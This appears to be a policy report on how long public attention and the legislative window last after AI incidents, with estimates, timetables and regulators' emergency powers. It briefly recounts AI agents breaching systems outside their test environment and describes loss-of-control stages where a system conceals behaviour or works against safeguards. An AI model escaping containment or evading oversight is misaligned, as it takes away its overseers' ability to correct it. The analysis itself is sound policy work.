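After a contained breach like the one at Hugging Face, intense public attention would probably last between five days and three weeks, and Congress might work seriously on a bill for two to six months. After a mass-casualty event that AI clearly caused, attention could last from three weeks to four months, and Congress could work on legislation for one to three years. After a disputed attack, both periods would probably fall in between, but legislators would spend much of that time on cybersecurity rather than AI.

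These ranges are judgements based on the half-lives and enactment lags of past events, adjusted for the ways an AI incident would differ.

### What lengthens or shortens a window

Deaths mainly raise the peak of attention. In García-Gavilanes and colleagues' data on the deadlier air crashes, peak views rose almost in proportion to the number of deaths, so ten times as many deaths would keep attention above a given level for a little over three half-lives longer. But deaths explained only 38% of the variation in peak views among those crashes.

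Attention probably also fades more slowly when the harm continues. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that the use of most hurricanes' hashtags on Twitter halved within a day or two, then for some storms declined more slowly over several weeks. The slow phase lasted about twice as long for Hurricane Maria as for any other storm, perhaps because the crisis in Puerto Rico continued. After another storm, a governor's fight with the Obama administration over recovery money kept people posting. An AI incident that left hospitals offline for weeks would probably stay in the news longer than a break-in that engineers fixed in a day.

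How long attention lasts also depends on the subject. On the news-sharing site Digg, interest in political stories faded fastest and interest in health stories lasted longest, according to *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion* (2015). An AI-designed pathogen might therefore hold attention longer than the hacking of a company.

How much attention an AI incident gets depends on how clearly it is attributed to AI. In November 2026 a run of computer failures halted American air travel and interrupted some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. The next day two senators wrote to the White House about AI-enabled threats. If an AI agent had caused one of those failures, people could easily have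 overlooked it among the others.

When a named company is at fault, committees can summon it and plaintiffs can sue it. On 29 September a campaign group sued OpenAI over the July breach, asking a Californian court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents the next day. Altman declined to appear. Lawsuits and hearings both give journalists dates to cover. But having a single culprit can also narrow the response, if legislators decide that one company was careless and leave its competitors alone.

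Repeated incidents can hold people's attention or bore them. Delayed disclosure by companies helps a little to hold attention, because it spreads the news out. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that OpenAI and other firms often revealed later breakouts weeks or months after they happened.

Congress needs less time to act when a remedy has already been drafted. For hacking by AI agents, Crowell & Moring list two bills that would let people sue developers, one from Senators Hawley and Murphy and one from Representative Trahan. But Congress has lacked a text that both parties accept. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the breach to its agents, Ted Cruz postponed his committee's work on AI bills until September because senators could not agree on a package. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* adds that the committee would turn to children's online safety that month instead.

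Competing news can come from inside the AI industry. In November, during a dispute over chip sales to China, Nvidia's chief executive resigned and returned 11 days later. Lau and colleagues give that story far more space than any safety incident.

Industry opposition looks weaker than it did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that campaign groups funded to support AI struggled to turn their spending into victories in the midterms. A Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) found that AI drove only 1% of votes, yet voters listed AI companies beside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Probably few voters would punish a legislator for either regulating AI or doing nothing.

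Rivalry with China gives opponents of regulation their best argument. After Sputnik, competition with the Soviet Union helped bills pass because they funded American science, but a safety law might slow American companies. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", as WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports. If a Chinese model caused the harm, the rivalry might speed up a law, though probably one that restricted Chinese models.

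The time left before the next election also matters. In early June, five months before the midterms, a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year. "It's June," she replied. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* found that many Democrats preferred to wait until they might control the outcome. An incident in early 2027 would come at a better time for legislation, because the next federal election would be almost two years away.

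### Leicht's case that the blame arrives too late

Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that advocates who count on a shock to change AI policy are taking a large risk, mainly because people may not learn that AI caused a disaster until "well past the window of political opportunity".

An AI-assisted cyberattack may look like any other, except that the fraudulent emails are a little more convincing or an amateur's code is surprisingly good. People deal with the power cuts and ransom demands first, and ask how the attackers became so capable much later. By then legislators may have passed rules on firewalls rather than AI. A pathogen also spreads much faster than information about its origin. Leicht writes that serious discussion of a laboratory leak as the source of COVID-19 began only years into the pandemic, and that governments have done little since to reduce the risk of such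 leaks.

He also thinks near-misses have almost no political influence, because few reach the national news. He expects only the first shock to have its full effect, because politicians form their views on AI the first time they have to. If a scandal over fake videos forces them to choose sides, their positions will be settled and laws will already exist when a later, more relevant disaster happens.

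Another way to judge a future warning shot is to ask whether it would meet a list of conditions:

- it is likely to happen, and early enough for governments to act on it;
- it is vivid, sudden and unexpected;
- people blame AI for it;
- they respond by wanting less AI development, not more;
- a workable policy is ready.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be vivid, but people might not blame AI for it. They also might not want less AI, because researchers would use AI to find a vaccine. An attack on a power grid could have a similar result if the obvious response was to give defenders better AI. This test counts a response as adequate only if it stops the development of superintelligence, so it is quite plausible that no warning shot ever leads to an adequate response. A law on incident reporting would fail this test, but the estimates below would count it as a success.

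### What 2026 says in reply

Lawmakers reacted to the Hugging Face breach even though nobody was hurt. Within two days of OpenAI's public announcement, Representatives Lieu and Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and fine them up to $20 million a day. By mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

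Other events without victims moved officials. Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April raised fears that attackers would exploit software flaws faster. By early May the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. President Trump signed a weaker, voluntary version on 2 June. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, is now planning hearings, according to *US senator readies AI safety hearings* in Tom's Guide.

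This evidence counts against Leicht's claim that near-misses don't matter, but it doesn't refute his point about timing. The July breach was easy to blame on AI because OpenAI, the company responsible, admitted it. Hugging Face had described an autonomous attacker five days earlier and suspected a leading AI company, but only OpenAI's statement settled the matter. If criminals used AI to attack a bank, the attack would be harder to blame on AI because they would not publish an account of it.

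The breach also may not have moved the Senate on its own. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bipartisan bill. Thune, however, had described such a bill in July.

Klonick, a law professor, supports another of Leicht's worries, that a shock can produce the wrong remedy. She thinks a kill switch fits OpenAI's account of the breach, in which the machine was too powerful to contain. In fact the company had lowered its own safeguards and misconfigured its test environment, and for those failures she recommends incident reports, independent audits and liability. Legislators who act within two days have little time to find out which account is right.

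### How the estimates work

Each estimate begins with a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to learn from.

The estimates for public attention use the half-life formula with a floor of 5, on a scale where a contained breach peaks at 100. Attention counts as intense while it is above 20. For a contained breach, the central half-life is four days, chosen so that attention stays intense for 11 days, the median length of the very large news stories that Litterer and colleagues measured.

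The estimate for a framework statute starts from a rough guess that between one in five and one in two serious crises ever lead to a broad law, or odds of between 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. It halves the odds for each feature that makes an AI incident harder to legislate on than a typical past crisis, and doubles them for each feature that makes it easier. Nobody has measured these effects, so the factor of two is just a round number.

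| Feature | Contained breach | Disputed attack | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Halve | No change | Double twice |
| Clear attribution to AI | No change | Halve | No change |
| Rivalry with China | Halve | Halve | No change |
| Resulting odds | 1:16 to 1:4 | 1:16 to 1:4 | 1:1 to 4:1 |
| Chance that a framework statute on AI ever passes | 6–20% | 6–20% | 50–80% |

The deaths in a mass-casualty event double the odds twice because the event would be far worse than most crises in the reference class. The estimate also assumes that so many deaths would outweigh the argument about China. The other six features do not change the odds. A named company, a draft bill and a hostile industry were common in past crises, such as the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Nobody can know in advance what other news will compete with an incident or how close an election will be. The estimate counts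 repeated incidents later, as a second shock.

The reference class could also be wrong. A bad enough AI failure might threaten the politicians who had to respond to it, which an oil spill never did. Governments took nuclear weapons extremely seriously without waiting for an accident. If politicians come to see AI the same way, all of these chances are too low.

The table gives the results. The two rows on framework statutes cover only broad federal laws on AI.

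| Judgement | Contained breach | Disputed attack | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense public attention | 5–19 days | 13–33 days | 24–127 days |
| Active official agenda | 2–6 months | 3–12 months | 12–39 months |
| Emergency measure | 6–12 weeks | 1–11 weeks | 3–45 days |
| Framework statute, if one passes | 10–26 months | 12–39 months | 2–26 months |
| Chance of that statute within two years | 3–14% | 3–10% | 35–56% |

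### A contained breach

With a peak of 100 and a half-life of four days, intense attention lasts 11 days. The range is 5 to 19 days, based on half-lives of 1.7 days (the figure for Wikipedia readers) and seven days.

For the official agenda, the closest case is the July 2026 breach, after which serious work on a bill lasted 58 to 75 days. In three other shocks that ended without a major law, the last important step forward or the decisive vote came on day 96 (the East Palestine derailment), day 101 (*Deepwater Horizon*) and day 124 (Sandy Hook). These cases suggest a window of two to four months. The upper end allows two more months for an incident at a better point in the calendar, because the summer recess and the election campaign used up much of the time after the July breach. Some activity lasts longer. In mid-November, four months after the breach, Trump's AI task force was still discussing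 how to encourage banks and energy companies to report attacks, though according to IBTimes UK it had announced no mandatory rules.

Emergency measures after contained incidents have been slow and mild. Trump's order on advanced models came within nine weeks of the Mythos preview. Governor Newsom's order came 60 days after OpenAI's finding, and the White House accord came 71 days after it. A range of six to twelve weeks covers all three cases with a margin on either side.

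If a framework statute passed, it would probably take between 10 months, as the incident-reporting act did after Colonial Pipeline, and 26 months, as the aircraft certification act did after the first 737 MAX crash. About 70% of the broad laws in the historical table passed within two years. Multiplying the 20% chance by 0.7 gives the upper figure of 14%. The lower figure of 3% is 6% multiplied by 0.5 instead of 0.7, in case milder events lead to slower laws.

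### A disputed attack

Suppose an attack halts a payment network for a week. Many people would notice at once, so the estimate uses double the peak, 200, and keeps attention there until payments resume. If the half-life is four days, attention then takes another 15 days to fall below the threshold, and the window lasts 22 days. With half-lives of 1.7 and seven days, the window lasts 13 and 33 days.

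This example quantifies Leicht's argument. By day 30, attention has fallen from 200 to about 9. If an investigator announced that day that an AI agent planned the attack, the finding would have to attract attention on its own. If attention halved only every three weeks, it would still be at 96 on day 30, and the delay would matter much less.

The Colonial Pipeline attack stayed on the official agenda for about ten months, and Congress passed a small response to the Equifax breach after eight months. A range of three to twelve months covers both cases, as well as the efforts that failed sooner. Executive action after the Colonial attack was faster. The White House issued an order within five days, and TSA issued its stricter directive after 74 days. All of these measures concerned cybersecurity, and measures taken after a disputed AI attack probably would too. The chance of a broad cybersecurity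 law within two years is 14–35%, which is the unadjusted figure for serious crises.

A law on AI would probably have to wait for an inquiry to settle what the AI did. The Kemeny Commission reported 216 days after the Three Mile Island accident, and the 9/11 Commission reported 1,045 days after the attacks. Intelligence reform became law 148 days after the 9/11 report. If an AI law followed its inquiry's report by the same interval, it would pass about 12 months after the incident on the Kemeny timeline and 39 months after it on the 9/11 timeline. An inquiry that took a year would leave only one year of the two for legislation. About half of past broad laws came within a year, so the chance of a law within two years would fall by half, from 6–20% to 3–10%. If the inquiry clearly blamed AI, the estimate would no longer need to be lowered for doubt about AI's role, and the chance of an eventual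 AI law would rise to 11–33%.

### A mass-casualty event

The estimate assumes that attention would peak ten times as high as after a contained breach and have a half-life of seven days, because funerals, investigations and fear of another attack would keep producing news. Intense attention would then last 42 days, or 24 days if the half-life were four days. If the half-life were three weeks, roughly the rate at which Americans stopped naming immigration as the country's top problem in early 2026, it would last 127 days.

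Congress was still passing laws in response to the September 11 attacks after 39 months, and the financial crisis and the 737 MAX crashes each led to a major law after about two years. The lower end of the agenda estimate is one year because a war or a recession could displace the subject. The range for an emergency measure runs from day 3, when the 737 MAX was grounded, to day 45, when the Patriot Act was signed. The fastest framework statute in the historical table, which created the TSA, took 69 days.

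These figures depend heavily on the word "clearly". If the deaths came from a pathogen whose origin scientists argued about, the event would belong with the disputed attacks, despite its death toll.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the number of days of intense attention when one assumption is changed at a time. The second shock is as large as the first and arrives on day 30. For the disputed attack, the second shock is a finding about AI rather than another week without payments.

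| Assumption | Contained breach | Disputed attack | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 11 | 22 | 42 |
| Half-life halved | 5 | 14 | 21 |
| Half-life doubled | 21 | 37 | 85 |
| Floor raised from 5 to 15 | 16 | 28 | 53 |
| Second shock on day 30 | 21 | 37 | 73 |

The half-life matters most for attention, partly because it is so uncertain. Published and implied figures range from under two days to about three weeks, far more than a twofold difference. Raising the floor to 15 has the smallest effect, but a floor of 20 would keep attention above the threshold indefinitely. The pollster's finding that AI drove 1% of votes suggests the floor is still low.

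A framework statute's chances depend more on whether there is a second shock than on the half-life of attention. Even if the half-life doubled, little attention would remain after ten months, when most such laws are still unfinished. A second shock can arrive once legislators have a text to vote on, as WorldCom's disclosure did. If a second shock doubled the odds of passage after a contained breach, the chance that a statute ever passes would rise from 6–20% to 11–33%. A second breach that looked just like the first might raise the odds much less.

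### What would show the estimates to be wrong

| Estimate | Contained breach | Disputed attack | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Still above a fifth of its peak after a month, with no new shock | Gone within days of the service's return | Gone within three weeks |
| Agenda | Leaders schedule a vote after more than six months, with no newer incident | Committees drop the subject within three months | Committees drop it within a year |
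| Emergency measure | A binding order on all frontier developers within a month | No order or directive within three months | None within 45 days |
| Framework statute | A broad AI law within ten months | A broad AI law before any inquiry reports | No broad law after 26 months |

A single case can refute a range of dates more easily than it can refute a probability. If Congress passed a framework statute within two years of one contained breach, an estimate of 3–14% could still be right. If it did so after two of the next three such breaches, the estimate would almost certainly be too low.

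One of these estimates, the half-life of four days, can already be tested against Google's search index for July and August 2026. If searches about the breach were still above a fifth of their peak in mid-August, four days is probably too short. OpenAI, METR and Redwood did not publish their reports on the breach until 26 August, so those reports would not explain the searches, although Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July could account for some of them.

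## How quickly would regulators need to act?

To use a ten-week window, regulators would need to restrict a dangerous model within days, and legislators would need to agree on a text within about a month. The EU, the US, the UK and China each have at least one power that could take effect within days, although some are untested and others cover only part of the problem. The legislators' deadline is harder to meet. Independent investigators took 37 days to report on the July breach, an easy case because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility.

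| Tool | Fastest use so far, or legal minimum | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU interim measure on a model | No minimum wait; no announced use | Keep a model off the EU market |
| EU fine | At least 21 days for the company to reply to the findings | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| US Commerce Department order | Hours, in June 2026 | Cut off foreign nationals' access |
| US federal regulation | About four years on average | Set lasting duties for an industry |
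| UK emergency regulations | Days; no government has used them | Nearly anything an act of Parliament can do, for 30 days |
| UK data protection notice | 24 hours | Stop a company from using personal data |
| Chinese limits on an AI agent | Described as swift, early 2026 | Restrict its use in state companies and agencies |

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its main powers are to evaluate models, restrict access to them and issue fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

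The Commission normally starts with a request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. An alert from the act's scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. Finally, the Commission can ask the company to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

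Few of these steps are compulsory. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation only before the Commission asks a company to reduce a systemic risk. A restriction or recall has to be "necessary and appropriate". Talks with the company beforehand are optional. The Commission formally "requests" these measures, but it can fine a company that refuses.

The Commission could act even faster under procedural rules it adopted on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the breach to its agents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that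 the company has broken the act. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Because of the second condition, the Commission can't use interim measures against a model merely because it is dangerous. A company might also argue in court that the AI Act doesn't authorise them, since its articles on enforcement against general-purpose models don't mention them. Keeping a model off the European market also wouldn't stop a company from testing it in California.

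The Commission has moved much more slowly than these rules allow. It sent its first requests for information 35 or 40 days after OpenAI's finding, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety questions in these requests were about outside testing and monitoring in general. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, 109 days after the finding. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that requests for information always come first, according to ECO's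 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Competition cases suggest that even interim measures can be slow. In 2019 the Commission imposed interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom, its first in 18 years, 112 days after opening the case. Politics may slow enforcement further. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google this summer, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the Commission to use its AI Act powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed without a public decision against any model.

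National regulators have acted faster. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug at OpenAI exposed some users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act quickly because it was enforcing a familiar law and needed only a provisional finding.

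### The United States

American officials can move within hours, but it is often unclear what law they are using. The clearest example is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models. Four days later, Shivaram (2026) reported in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that confusion remained about the administration's legal authority to suspend AI technology.

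The order resembled an export control because it barred foreign nationals. Congress exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure, and the department can impose one by writing to a single company. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. An export control works well for limiting who can use a model, but it is much less useful when the model is misbehaving inside an American company's test environment, as happened in July.

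Other emergency powers fit that case poorly too. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct companies to meet national defence needs, mostly by requiring them to supply goods or services. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI companies to share safety test results, in an order that President Trump later revoked. The act could presumably support a similar demand for the logs of a breach, but using it to make a company stop running a model would be new.

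The law's reach is already in dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to get unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, as saying that no government had used the law to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe. Anthropic refused the demand, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk under a procurement statute. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* notes that officials acted through a 72-hour ultimatum, without a new regulation or a vote in Congress. This should worry anyone who wants the president to have faster powers over AI, because the administration moved quickly to try to weaken a company's safeguards.

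Trump's June executive order on advanced models raises similar doubts. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing and notes that, as of October, the administration had not published the framework or made clear which models it covers. Companies may well cooperate, but one that wanted to challenge the order would have plenty of arguments against it.

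Ordinary rulemaking gives an agency a firmer legal footing but takes far longer. The agency drafts a proposal, sends it to the White House for review, publishes it for comment, answers the comments, and sends the final version for another review. If each review lasts the full 90 days, the comment period lasts 60 days, and a major rule then waits 60 days to take effect, the process takes 300 days, not counting drafting. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average.

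An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. After the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, the Interior Department used this exception to announce new drilling safety rules within 163 days. But the department already had authority over offshore drilling, and no federal agency has comparable authority over the safety of AI models. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

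### Britain and China

The AI Security Institute lacks powers, but British ministers could act without new legislation. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations to do almost anything an act of Parliament could. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate. Disruption to the supply of money or to health services can count, so an AI agent that halted a payment network might qualify, but the July breach almost certainly would not. Ministers have been reluctant to use the act. During the COVID-19 pandemic they chose to introduce a new law instead, which Parliament passed in six days.

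The data protection regulator can require a company to comply with an urgent notice after 24 hours, but only over its use of personal data. After a contained breach, ministers would have to rely on persuasion for anything else. They could ask a developer to withdraw a model or let the institute examine it, and stop buying the developer's products if it refused.

China has done the most to include AI in its emergency planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and describes what a company should do before, during and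 after an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that its preparations for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. But Chinese regulators have a speed advantage because they already require companies to register public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, although restricting the state's own use of a product is easier than shutting the product down.

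### How long it takes to find out what happened

If public attention to the July breach had a half-life of four days, it would have been back to its baseline by day 37, when METR and Redwood reported. The reports could still attract new attention, but legislators who waited for them would have acted after most of the public alarm had faded.

Thirty-seven days may be close to the minimum for a complicated AI incident. OpenAI had the logs, admitted responsibility and gave outsiders access. Without that cooperation, an investigator would first have to work out whose system was involved and then fight to get the evidence. Virkkunen told ECO that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected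 Europe.

Investigations could also get harder. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked the companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If an agent's recorded reasoning no longer shows what it was trying to do, investigators will have to infer that from its actions.

Better access would save investigators time. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to everything the company's own employees can see, including the weights and the computers that run the model, and can have the company switch off any logging that would track its inspectors. Publishing early findings would also save time. Air accident investigators normally publish a preliminary report within about 30 days, giving the facts established so far without naming a cause, and take a year or more over the final one. A similar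 preliminary report on an AI incident would give legislators reliable facts while the public was still paying attention.

### How far AI advances while a law is pending

A law also has to suit the AI systems that exist when it takes effect. One measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. Later estimates are slower. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter threshold of 80% success. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months. Over METR's whole series, which starts in 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days (6.4 months).

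If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of L days. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles twice during an eight-month enactment lag and six times during a two-year lag.

| Time since the incident | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days (independent reports) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Ten weeks | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
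| Eight months | 7 times | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| Two years | 295 times | 64 times | 13 times |

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about two working days. A fourfold rise would take it to eight working days, and a 64-fold rise to about six months of full-time work. The six-month figure is very uncertain, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and two years is a long time to extend a trend. Companies may also slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. A model with four times the horizon does not pose four times the danger, since METR's tasks are mostly software work.

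Even in the slowest column, though, a statute that Congress passed two years after an incident would apply to systems with horizons at least 13 times as long as the original system's. A list of forbidden capabilities could be out of date before the president signed it. Duties to report incidents, keep logs and admit inspectors would stay relevant longer, because they don't depend on what a model can do. The usual way to keep a law current is to let an agency fill in the technical details, but a four-year rulemaking would bring back the same delay.

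### A timetable for ten weeks

If Congress is in session and the window lasts 70 days after a company is identified as responsible, both chambers would need to pass the same text by about day 58, because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill. If a senator objects, the procedural votes alone can take a week, and the House may then want changes. Allowing two weeks for all of that is tight, and would still require the Senate to start debate by day 44.

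| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Officials order the company to keep its logs and model weights, and impose any interim restriction |
| 7 | A committee announces a hearing, usually with a week's notice |
| 14 | Executives testify in public |
| 28 | Sponsors from both parties agree on a text |
| 30 | Investigators publish a preliminary account of the facts |
| 40 | The committee amends and approves the bill |
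| 44 | The Senate begins its debate |
| 58 | Both chambers have passed the same text |
| 70 | The president signs |

The response in the first three days depends on people knowing whom to call. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended that the federal government write response plans with defined triggers, run drills, staff a hotline with AI specialists and settle which agency is responsible for what. If officials spend the first week arguing about jurisdiction, the company may retrain the model before they ask for it.

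In the first month, the hearing on day 14 is the last event likely to fall within the period of intense attention after a contained breach. The day 28 deadline is awkward because sponsors would have to agree on a text nine days before the point at which independent investigators reported in 2026. They could settle the parts that don't depend on the cause of the breach, such as incident reporting and access for investigators, and leave the technical remedies for the committee vote on day 40. They would also need a proposal drafted in advance, since four weeks is too short to write and negotiate a bill.

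Congress created the TSA about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, but 71 days into the July case, senators still had not agreed on the text of an AI bill. A narrow law on reporting and evidence might be possible in ten weeks. A framework statute would almost certainly take longer, unless many people had died.

### The case for speed and the case for delay

The best argument for acting quickly is that some AI failures may become impossible to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for losing control of an AI system. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's developers explains that at level 3 people can still intervene and correct the system. At level 4 that ability may start to break down, because the system may be concealing its behaviour or working against its safeguards. If a regulator waits for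 a full investigation at level 3, the system could reach level 4 before the investigation ends. In an opinion column in The Progressive, a student argues that governments need the legal authority to shut down a dangerous system in place before a crisis begins, because weeks of debate in Congress would be too slow.

But the IST researchers also warn against "a rushed intervention in the middle of a dramatic crisis moment" and prefer systematic monitoring. They expect people to lose control of AI gradually, through many small failures. If they are right, a government that reacts only to dramatic incidents will act too late, even if it responds to them quickly.

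Acting quickly can also lead to a law that addresses the wrong cause. On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board, and many officials suspected a bomb or a missile. Ten days later a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics. In September a commission led by Vice President Al Gore recommended better detection of explosives in luggage, and on 9 October, 84 days after the crash, President Clinton signed a law with new aviation security measures. Four years after the crash, investigators concluded that fuel vapour in one of the aircraft's tanks had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The Federal Aviation Administration did not complete its main rule on making fuel tanks less flammable until 2008.

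The security measures had some value, because terrorists did threaten airliners. But legislators spent the period of greatest public concern on a danger that had not caused the crash, and the correct remedy took twelve years. The kill-switch bill, introduced 34 days before the independent reports, could also be the wrong remedy, as Klonick warned.

Waiting also has risks, which are easier to overlook. Legislators who wait for better evidence may be ignored once they have it, as the intelligence committees were when Congress ignored their 2002 proposal for a single intelligence director. Evidence about an AI system also becomes outdated, since the company may already have replaced the system. On the whole, there is a strong case for delaying detailed technical rules but a weak one for delaying duties to preserve and share evidence, which make sense whatever the cause turns out to be.

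### Interim measures with an expiry date

A regulator can often justify a temporary restriction with less evidence than a permanent law would need. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, before any investigation had finished, because the two flights had followed similar paths. After a contained AI breach, a regulator might similarly order the company to stop one kind of test until it has isolated its computers from the internet. Such an order would be much narrower than the one the Commerce Department issued in June.

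The order should last long enough for investigators to report and for legislators to respond. The July reports came after 37 days, and Congress needed 35 days to finish its bill after WorldCom. Together these add up to 72 days, so a 90-day order would leave 18 days to spare. If legislation took eight months, officials would need to renew the order twice. If it took two years, they would need to renew it eight times, and the order would no longer be temporary in practice. One safeguard would be to require officials to publish their findings before each renewal.

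The EU's procedural rules set no time limit on interim measures against an AI model, although European competition law requires one. Britain's emergency regulations expire after 30 days, which is probably too short for an AI investigation unless ministers renewed them.

In late May 2010, more than five weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months as an interim measure. A federal judge blocked the order in June because the department had not justified such a broad ban. The department issued a new order in July with more supporting evidence, announced emergency safety rules at the end of September and lifted the ban in October, ahead of schedule.

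The ban gave the department time to write better rules, though it also made a statute seem less urgent. But legislators facing an expiring order on an AI model would have to pass a law or let the restriction lapse, because no American agency has clear authority to replace the order with a lasting safety rule.

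## Should advocates prepare before a crisis?

Advocates of AI regulation should probably prepare before a crisis. Several of the best-known crisis laws used proposals developed years earlier, and a two-month window is too short to develop one from scratch. But having a draft ready doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. Companies that want weak rules can prepare too, and early drafting can speed up bad proposals as easily as good ones.

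The main argument for preparing is that a bill can take longer to negotiate than the window stays open. After the Hugging Face breach, senators talked for about ten weeks without agreeing on a text, and reaching one that both parties accept usually takes much longer. In August 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts, to propose a national strategy on cybersecurity. The commission published its recommendations 19 months later, including one for a law on incident reporting, and Congress took two more years to pass that law. If a bill needs nine months of drafting and bargaining and the window lasts two months, its supporters have to finish seven months of the work before the window opens.

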